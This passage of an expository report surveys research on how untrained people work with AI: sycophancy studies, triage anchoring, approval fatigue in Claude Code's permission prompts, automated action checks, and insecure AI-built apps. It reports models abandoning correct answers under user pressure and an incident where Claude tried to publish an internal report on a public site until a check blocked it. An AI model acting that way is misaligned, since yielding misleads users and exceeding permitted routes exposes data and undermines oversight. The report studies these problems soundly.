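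Such agreement can do serious harm. Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, a man with leukemia who refused treatment in 2025 after a chatbot reinforced his false belief that he had a rare complication. Two doctors disagreed with the chatbot, which had cited their research. Riley eventually agreed to treatment, but too late, and died of the cancer.

### Where the tendency to yield comes from

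A common explanation for why chatbots agree with users' mistakes is that developers train them on human approval. Developers show people two replies to the same message, ask which is better, and train the model to write replies like the preferred ones. A rater who shares the user's mistake, or who cannot check the facts, may prefer a reply that politely agrees to one that correctly disagrees. Like an untrained user, this rater has to judge an answer by how it sounds. Over many comparisons, these preferences train the model to agree. *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to such judgments.

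Training on human approval is probably only part of the reason models give up right answers when users object. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example conversations, and after that to produce replies that people prefer. When a user objected to a right answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept it. All the later versions gave up right answers more often than their base models, even those that had only reached the imitation stage. Preference training then reduced the problem in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models.

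Models were less likely to drop a right answer they strongly favored, but they still sometimes did. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions by how strongly each model favored the right answer. In the fifth of questions where that preference was strongest, the fully trained models dropped between 6% and 52% of their right answers when the user simply objected. When the user named a different answer, several models dropped the right answers they favored most almost as often as those they favored least.

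Another kind of influence was already present in the base models. Putting "I think the answer is B" before a question made the model more likely to choose B. So did "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't claim that B is correct. This mention shifted the models at least half as far as saying that a professor had given B as the answer. This may be one reason leading questions are risky. A user who asks whether stress could be causing their headache makes that answer more likely just by mentioning stress.

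### Holding an answer and still accepting correction

The chatbot could have held to the well-supported answer that the saving is 36%, because the second discount applies to $80. It could have added that the saving would be 40% only if the shop takes both discounts off the full price, which the shopper could check on the sign.

Untrained users are sometimes right, and they may know something the model does not, such as what a sign says. A model that never changed its answers would stay wrong whenever a user correctly disagreed with it. A fair test therefore has to measure both how often a model abandons right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones.

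In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then gave the same objection every time, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model could write before giving its final answer.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
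| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

With a longer limit on reasoning, both Qwen models did better when doubted. OLMo did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Lee argues that a short limit cuts off the reasoning that would have led to a correction.

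The arithmetic of the override rule also determines whether a user's doubt helps, except that here the model changes the answer. If a model is right with probability *a* and, when disputed, abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, disputing every answer raises accuracy only when *c*/*k* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). Qwen3-4B with long replies has a *c*/*k* of 3.2, which is high enough for a model that is right 66% of the time. A model with the same *c* and *k* that started at 95% accuracy would fall to about 84%.

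Real users do not dispute every answer. If a user disputes a share *w* of the wrong answers and a share *r* of the right ones, the condition becomes

(*w*/*r*) × (*c*/*k*) > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The user's ability to spot errors and the model's ability to reconsider have effects that multiply. For the 95% accurate model, the right-hand side is 19, so the user would have to be about six times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one. Someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong is about equally likely to dispute either (*w*/*r* is about 1), so their objections would do more harm than good.

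Lee's correction rates may also be higher than those in everyday use, because a model that drops a wrong answer to a four-option question and guesses among the other three would be right a third of the time. Results were less encouraging in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), where the models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers after pushback but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* likewise reports that objections without content led models to give up right answers but not to correct wrong ones.

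Attempts to remove sycophancy can also remove useful corrections. Lee adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, which was answering without reasoning first, to make it keep its answers. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found similar trade-offs with several methods, and traced sycophancy and useful correction to overlapping parts of the models.

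Written instructions seem to work better, at least in large models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a preferred answer over five messages. On average, the models gave in to pressure without good reason in 33% of the conversations designed to test sycophancy. An instruction to prioritize accuracy cut this to 5%. With or without the instruction, the models always changed their position when the evidence called for it. These scenarios are harder than ordinary conversations because Pulipaka and colleagues favored ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed.

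The accuracy instruction made the replies colder. All eight models failed more often to properly acknowledge the user's feelings and circumstances, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% of the conversations designed to test this. An instruction that also asked for warmth avoided this problem in the four models that received it, and still cut sycophancy by roughly half or more. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere. Small models may also be harder to instruct. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and the instruction had no measurable effect.

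### When later facts do not improve the answer

A model can also fail to use new facts properly. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in emergency triage, where a nurse rates how urgently each patient needs care. Six models rated cases from 1 (most urgent) to 5, first from the complete patient record. Separately, they gave ratings at five points during a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The first point came after four utterances, which covered the patient's reason for coming.

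The scores below measure agreement with the correct ratings across 425 simulated conversations. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large mistakes count more than small ones.

| Model | Complete record | First four utterances | Whole conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
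| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The rest of the conversation barely helped the models, and some did worse with it. Three emergency clinicians who read 50 of the same conversations scored between 0.89 and 0.94, so the necessary facts were there. The clinicians could choose when to give their rating and tended to wait. Under the same rules, most models decided earlier, and the best model scored 0.30.

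The models could find important facts in the later turns but did not use them well. Claude and GPT listed more warning signs for the most urgent patients than for the least urgent. Yet as the conversation went on, the four open models assigned less and less probability to the correct rating. By the end, that probability was typically between a sixth and a half of its value after the first four utterances.

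Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, the problem the patient gives as their reason for coming. Their experiments support this only in part. Deleting stretches of the later conversation barely changed the scores, as expected if the models anchor on the complaint. But moving the complaint to the end also made little difference, and deleting it altogether lowered scores by at most 0.09 once the model had read everything else. Coming first does not seem to give the complaint extra influence. There is stronger evidence that more facts did not lead to better ratings.

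The size of the problem is also uncertain. On 50 conversations written by clinicians, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.63 by the end, much closer to their results with complete records, but they did not reliably improve between the first rating and the last. The comparison with complete records also changes both the timing and the format of the information, since a record puts in order the facts that are scattered through a conversation.

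This could make a patient's poor opening description hard to correct. If someone begins with "maybe food poisoning" and mentions their missed insulin five messages later, they depend on the model to reassess the whole case.

### When a task arrives in pieces

A chatbot can keep part of an early answer even after the user mentions a fact that rules it out. Suppose someone asks for a dinner menu for eight, and the chatbot suggests one with an almond cake. The user then mentions a budget, two vegetarian guests and, finally, a nut allergy. The chatbot changes the main course and lowers the cost, but keeps the almond cake. If it had been given all the facts at once, it would probably have chosen another dessert.

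In 2025, Laban and colleagues gave models the same tasks either complete in one message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was about 30% lower when the task came in pieces, according to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). *SeDT* (2026) reports that the models gave too little attention to requirements introduced mid-conversation.

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to models becoming less reliable over several turns, while *Intent Mismatch* attributes it to misunderstanding. A model fills the gaps in an early message with guesses, and the simulated users in the original test never corrected those guesses. Rewriting the user's messages to make their meaning clear recovered much of the lost performance in a range of models. A user could try something similar by putting every requirement into one message in a new conversation, but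 they would still have to know which facts matter.

Training also helps. *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed most of the gap by teaching five models to hold back until they had the whole task, then answer as they would have if given it all at once. This also explains why taking several turns need not be harmful. The symptom assistants that did better by interviewing their users asked for the facts first, so they had fewer early guesses to undo.

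No published test appears to have repeated Laban and colleagues' comparison on the leading models of late 2026. The triage study, which used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, comes closest. But each model read a transcript and never had to revise its own answer, so the results are little help in judging whether newer models still build on their early guesses.

### Differences by apparent user background

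How a person writes can also change the answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese-language requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models, and another model scored the replies out of five.

Less fluent requests generally got worse replies. Zhou and colleagues rated each request from 1 to 4 on several qualities, including vocabulary, organization and mechanics such as spelling. A one-point improvement in one quality went with a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their replies, but they tended to match weak organization and a limited vocabulary. People who use a chatbot because they find writing in English difficult may therefore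 get less help than fluent writers.

Some of this difference may not be due to fluency. One of the qualities was how fully the request developed its ideas, and a less developed request gives the model less to work with, whoever wrote it. The scores for reply quality also agreed only moderately with human ratings. Most importantly, these were writing tasks, so the results do not show whether less fluent users get more factual errors. Zhou and colleagues also did not vary the user's apparent level of education, which can differ a great deal between people who write equally fluent English.

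A language model's advice can depend on who the patient appears to be. Srirag and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues in which models rated patients from marginalized groups as needing more urgent care than other patients with the same clinical details. This errs on the side of caution, but it could still send people to hospital unnecessarily.

Claims about expertise also affect the answer. The models that Yao and colleagues tested generally gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as almost always wrong. But the user's own "I insist the answer is" swayed them most, so a layperson who insists on a wrong answer can have more influence than an expert who calmly states the right one.

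## When the human must carry out advice, approve actions or take over

A person can ask a clear question, get the right answer and believe it, and still be unable to carry it out. Suppose someone with a burst pipe in the kitchen asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot tells them to close the main water valve, which is probably where the supply pipe enters the house. They find two valves there and close the one for the heating, so the kitchen keeps flooding.

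A written test would never reveal this mistake, because the test ends with the answer. In real life, the person must also carry out the advice, and the team succeeds only if both steps go right. If a person carries out correct advice successfully 30% of the time, improving the AI's accuracy from 95% to 99% raises the success rate only from 28.5% to 29.7%.

People also have to act when they take over from a machine in an emergency or approve something an AI agent is about to do. Their mistakes can then do damage before anyone can correct them.

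### Following advice in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI advice on physical work. Language models had already outscored experts on written questions about laboratory work, and the researchers tested whether that knowledge would help beginners in the laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and attempted five tasks without a teacher during 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

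Three of the tasks made up the main workflow. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was on one task, which 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group completed, but even that difference was not quite large enough to rule out chance.

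Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the workflow. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest harm) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). People with the models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

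One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or skill that is easier to show than to describe. Someone can read a correct description of a hand movement several times and still do it wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because videos show the movements.

But beginners were limited by more than their manual skill, which may not have been the main limit. The researchers had expected beginners to find the task with that 68.8% success rate difficult because it required manual skill. People did much worse on a task that required more analysis, and the models often gave wrong answers on that task. The model group requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but chose the right ones about as often. An expert might have noticed the models' errors, but a beginner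 had little to check them against.

Heavy users of the models were also not significantly more likely to succeed than light users on the one task with enough successes to analyze. Between the second week and the eighth, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Newer models would probably make fewer of these analytical errors. That could raise success on tasks where wrong advice was the obstacle, but it could help much less when a person has the right instructions but unsteady hands.

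### The irony of automation

The novices in the laboratory had to do all the physical work themselves, whereas in an automated factory or cockpit the machine does most of the work and a person steps in only when it cannot handle a situation. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks that no one could automate and the tiring job of watching the machine. It also takes away the routine work that gave them practice. Operators therefore need more training than they did before automation, because they must handle rare and critical situations with skills they seldom use.

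Suppose an operator handles 1,000 cases a year and gets 95% of the 990 ordinary ones and 70% of the 10 hard ones right, or about 948 in total. The company then buys a machine that handles the ordinary cases with 99% accuracy and passes the hard ones to the operator. Without daily practice, the operator now gets only half of the hard cases right. The total rises to about 985, but the operator fails on five hard cases a year instead of three. If the hard cases are the ones in which mistakes kill people, the change may do more harm than good.

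*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An experienced programmer who hands coding over to an agent may slowly lose the ability to find faults in the code. A beginner who has always used an agent may never acquire that ability, so refreshing old skills will not help. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. It is a position paper, and it describes the evidence on agents as still emerging. The evidence from aviation is older and includes well-documented disasters.

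### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby traffic and, if a collision is likely, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The Tupolev's crew received opposite instructions from TCAS and the air traffic controller, and had seconds to choose between them. TCAS is not AI in the current sense, but users of AI may face the same problem.

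Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders, radio recordings and radar. This timeline follows BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew starts to obey about two seconds later |
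| 33 | Copilot points out the order to climb, and the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot again says that it is telling them to climb | |
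| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

A spare pilot with no official role on the flight twice pointed out the order to climb. The instructor, who the investigators considered to be in command, had 8,500 hours of flying experience. He had already asked for a descent while the controller was still speaking, so following TCAS meant reversing a descent the crew had just begun. The pilot briefly pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction to descend. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

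The copilot noticed that the controller had given the wrong direction and said that the other aircraft was on the left, but the crew could not see the controller's more serious problems. He had noticed the conflict too late, and he was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice that his company had tolerated for years. Apart from the wrong direction and the conflicting order from TCAS, the crew had little reason to suspect that the usually reliable controller was giving worse advice than TCAS this time.

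The Tupolev's pilots and navigator had all received TCAS training about a year and a half before the collision, and their conversation shows that at least some of them understood the order. But none of the crew had done line-oriented flight training, in which a crew works together through a realistic flight in a simulator. BFU found that the published rules and instructions on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment manufacturers had reached different interpretations of what pilots should do because the international rules were ambiguous.

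The Boeing's pilots had regularly done line-oriented training, and they obeyed TCAS promptly. But the controller had not told them to do the opposite, so the difference can't be credited to their training. A clear rule about which instruction takes priority might have helped the Tupolev's crew more than better flying skills. They had 36 seconds between the order to climb and the collision, too little time to work out such a rule themselves.

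### Giving up sooner without AI

People's willingness to keep trying without help can fall much faster than pilots' skills fade through lack of practice, which may take years. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then the researchers took the assistant away.

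In the reading experiment, people in the AI group answered five questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then three without it. The control group answered all eight without AI, but had a sidebar of general test-taking tips that also disappeared before the last three questions. The session took only about 13 minutes. On the last three questions, the AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. Even if people would have answered every skipped question correctly, the extra skipping would explain only about half of the 13-point gap, so the AI group also did worse on the questions they attempted.

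Part of the reason may be that the AI group had less practice. By the time the test began, the control group had worked through five questions on their own, and the AI group may have worked through none. The experiment cannot separate the effect of using AI from the effect of missing that practice, but the distinction hardly matters for someone who has to take over from an AI, because delegating the work means missing the practice.

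How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In one of the mathematics experiments, participants who asked it directly for answers did worse on the final test than every other group, and worse than they had done before using the AI. They had chosen to use it that way, so they may also have been less motivated from the start. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which the experiments tested. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes ordinary effort feel slow, and people who never struggle with a problem may never find out what they can do alone.

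Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their results don't show a lasting loss of ability. The effect might have disappeared by the next day. But when an AI fails mid-task, the person has to take over immediately, so even a short-lived effect could do harm.

### How an AI agent asks for permission

An AI agent can act without a person to carry out its advice, but designers often make it ask first to keep some control. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, the user types a goal and the model chooses a first step, such as editing a file or running a command. The program shows the user this step and waits for approval. If the user approves, it carries out the step and passes the result back to the model, which chooses the next one. One goal can produce dozens of these approval prompts. Companies, and in some cases lawmakers, rely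 on such human approval as a safeguard.

A bookkeeper might ask an agent to tidy up a folder of invoices. The agent then asks to run a command that would permanently delete a subfolder called "old". The bookkeeper knows that last year's invoices are in there and that the tax office may ask for them, but the prompt shows a line of code, which they cannot read. They have approved eleven similar lines this morning without trouble, so they approve this one. They knew enough to prevent the loss, but they could not tell from the prompt what the command would delete.

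Users can easily get into the habit of approving commands without reading them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, about three in four users will see no dangerous commands in their first 300 prompts. But each refusal immediately stops the work, and the user then has to explain what they want instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

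Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more telling. A plan describes the agent's intended work in terms closer to the user's own goals, so more people can judge it. Some of these rejections must also reflect users' preferences rather than safety concerns.

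A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who notices. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic then compared their decisions with those of an automated check, a separate AI model that reviews each action before it runs:

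| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check blocked 89.0% of the commands by itself. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised that to only 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed, but they caught 6. These pairs therefore made a poor parallel system, both because the testers caught so few commands and because the check also caught most of those.

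The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains the drop, although the longer sessions may have differed in other ways.

The 13.6% figure is best treated as rough, because Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product and the testers had none of their own files at risk. People who stood to lose their own work might have read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which probably kept them more alert than ordinary users, and a bookkeeper is unlikely to be better than a professional tester at recognizing a dangerous command.

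### New and experienced users

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

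Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users have stopped checking every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. This is plausible, but other explanations could contribute. An agent that never pauses for approval gives its user more occasions to interrupt, and people who stay for 750 sessions were probably more skilled than average to begin with. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correction. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, but in another 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

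Someone who cannot tell when an agent is going wrong cannot supervise it this way, however many sessions they have run. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. When sessions ran into trouble, novices reached a verified success in 4% of them and experts in 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

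These figures probably exaggerate the effect of expertise. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse, and a session in which Claude keeps correcting the user is likely to be going badly anyway. "Novice" here also means someone unfamiliar with the task, who may or may not be a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must follow can evidently do quite well without being able to write the program.

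Success counted as verified only when there was evidence for it, such as passing tests, saved code or a user's confirmation that the program worked. A program can have all of this evidence behind it and still let strangers read its data.

### Software that its owner cannot inspect

The social network Moltbook, where AI agents post, comment and vote, launched on 28 January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, announced that AI had built it from his vision for the architecture and that he had not written a single line of code. Three days after the launch, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could get a key to the whole database from the web page's source, as *The Vibe Coding Security Crisis* (2026) recounts. The database held 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. wiwi (2026), in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*,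 adds that the database was misconfigured and let outsiders write to it as well as read it. They could have impersonated any agent on the site or changed any public post.

Schlicht works in technology, but by his own account he was publishing code he had not written, so in this respect he was in the same position as a layperson. Pages loaded, agents posted, and nothing a visitor would normally see revealed the open database. A prompt asking Schlicht to approve the database settings would have helped only if he had known what they meant, or if the prompt had explained plainly that anyone on the internet could read and change everything.

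People can find some faults without reading code. *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026) describes an AI-built app, promoted on the app-building platform Lovable, that exposed 18,697 user records, including those of students. Its login logic was reversed, so it blocked legitimate users and gave full access to people who had not logged in. The owner could have discovered this by opening the app without logging in, which takes no programming skill but does require knowing that the check is worth trying.

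A larger survey suggests that such exposures are numerous. According to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026), the security company RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Netlify and Replit. About 5,000 of them, or roughly 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate information. Many of the others were presumably public on purpose. The survey does not show how many of the creators were non-programmers, or whether professionals would have exposed less.

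According to PPC Land, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that users can switch an app between public and private with a single click, and Lovable said that configuration was ultimately the creator's responsibility. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, doubted that leaving this to users could work. In comments quoted in eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data*, he said that his own mother builds apps with Lovable and would not think about role-based access, the rules about which users may see which data.

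According to wiwi, Zvi also said that the apps' privacy settings were public by default. If so, both sides could be right about the facts. A single click protects an app only if its creator knows the setting exists. Creators who don't know about it get the company's default, so making that default private would protect the people whom a warning or a setting fails to reach.

### Limits and undo instead of prompts

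Designers of agents can likewise make a dangerous action impossible or reversible instead of relying on the user to recognize it. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can work without reaching anything outside. Limited permissions restrict what an agent can do with particular files and accounts, so an agent with permission only to read the bookkeeper's invoices could not delete them, even if the bookkeeper approved the deletion. Version control, which programmers use to keep earlier versions of their files, lets a user review the agent's edits and restore an earlier version.

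These protections work as well on the five-hundredth action as on the first. Undo also makes the untrained user's job easier. The bookkeeper could not predict what a line of code would do to the "old" folder, but they could notice afterwards that last year's invoices were missing and restore them if the system had kept a copy.

Most of what agents do seems to be reversible. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones. A system that asked the user about only those four could explain each in plain language, and the user would be much more likely to read four explanations than 500 lines of code. However, Claude itself classified each action in isolation, and the 0.8% figure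 doesn't measure how much harm the irreversible actions do.

Undoing an action can't take back data that a stranger has already copied. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt. Deleting the page afterwards would have been too late if anyone had found it first. A sandbox with no internet access would also have stopped the attempt, but it would have blocked the upload the user wanted too. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

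Closing Moltbook's database would have taken a safer default, or a check of the finished site by a person or system able to recognize the problem. No restriction on where the agent could work while building the site would have closed it, because the founder wanted the site on the public internet.

Users also remove protections that get in their way. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Almost all of them had at least one rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. Protections therefore have to let people do their ordinary work, or the people who most need them will soon remove them.

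In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team users of Claude Code, so the check reviews most actions instead of the user. Whether an AI should take over such decisions depends on more than whether it catches more bad commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

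Mitchell and colleagues would rather developers did more to support the human reviewer. They propose deliberate pauses at important moments and displays that help people catch up on what the agent has been doing. They also warn that reflexive approval could affect people other than the user who gives it. If developers train future agents on what people approved, the bookkeeper's click would be treated as evidence that deleting the folder was a good idea.

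The two approaches can work together, since a person who sees four prompts a day can give each one more attention than a person who sees 500. But a pause only gives people time, and they may still lack the knowledge to judge what they are approving. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A shop owner who can't read the changes an agent makes to the shop's payment system could follow that advice only by finding somebody who can.

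## When an untrained user improves the result

Most people get better results with a good AI than without one, even if they use it clumsily. Improving on the AI's own answers is harder, because the person has to contribute something the AI lacks. Untrained people have done this in several experiments, but in the most closely analyzed recent one, whether they did depends on how the AI is tested alone.

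### The ChatBench experiment

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, into conversations. The questions covered mathematics from elementary to college level, conceptual physics and moral reasoning. Online workers answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. They earned 10 cents for each right answer.

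Some workers had to answer each of the nine questions alone before they could open the chat, while others could use the chatbot immediately. Kong and colleagues used the first group's answers to estimate trust in AI. Workers in both groups couldn't copy and paste the questions, so they had to retype or rephrase them. In one question, for example, they had to identify which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. A worker who asked the chatbot only how rounding works could get a good explanation and still have to work out that the answer was 559.

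The workers who answered before using the chatbot went on to correct 54% of their wrong answers after using it, and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, a 2026 analysis of the same experiment by Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann, covers 667 people and 11,008 answers. People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. After adjustment for question difficulty and individual ability, Llama raised accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by an estimated 24. The gains were largest on the hardest questions and for the least able people.

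The least able people gained the most from AI because they had the most mistakes to fix. Riedl and Weidmann used their statistical model to simulate how each person would have done on each question with and without AI. With GPT-4o, the least able third went from a wrong answer to a right one on 41% of questions, compared with 24% for the most able third. But at every ability level, people corrected about 70% of the answers they would have gotten wrong alone and got about 15% of the answers they would have gotten right alone wrong.

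### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann also wanted to know whether the people who do best alone are the ones who do best with AI. They adapted a method from exam scoring called item response theory, which gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. They also estimated two difficulties for each question, since a calculation that is hard to do alone may be easy with a chatbot. Someone whose ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 1 on the model's scale has about a 73% chance of getting it right. For answers not used to fit it, the model's predictions were clearly better than those of a version with one ability per person.

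Ability without AI and ability with AI had a correlation of only 0.34 in the main analysis, but that estimate relied on three solo answers per person. Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64. The higher figure deserves more weight, and it implies that solo ability accounts for about 41% of the variation in ability with AI. Much of the variation is still unexplained, so a mediocre mathematician can outperform a better one when both have a chatbot.

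AI also narrowed the skill gap between people. Riedl and Weidmann report a 59% reduction, but that is the drop in variance. The standard deviation, which is closer to what most people mean by a gap, fell by a little over a third. Some of the narrowing came from the test format, because people who already got most questions right had little room to improve.

To find out what makes someone good at working with AI, Riedl and Weidmann looked for signs of theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows or intends. In a chat, this means keeping track of what information the AI has and what it still needs. They had GPT-4.1 score each person's messages from 0 to 5. Messages scored higher if they supplied missing background or challenged a doubtful step, and lower if they said "answer this question" without including the question.

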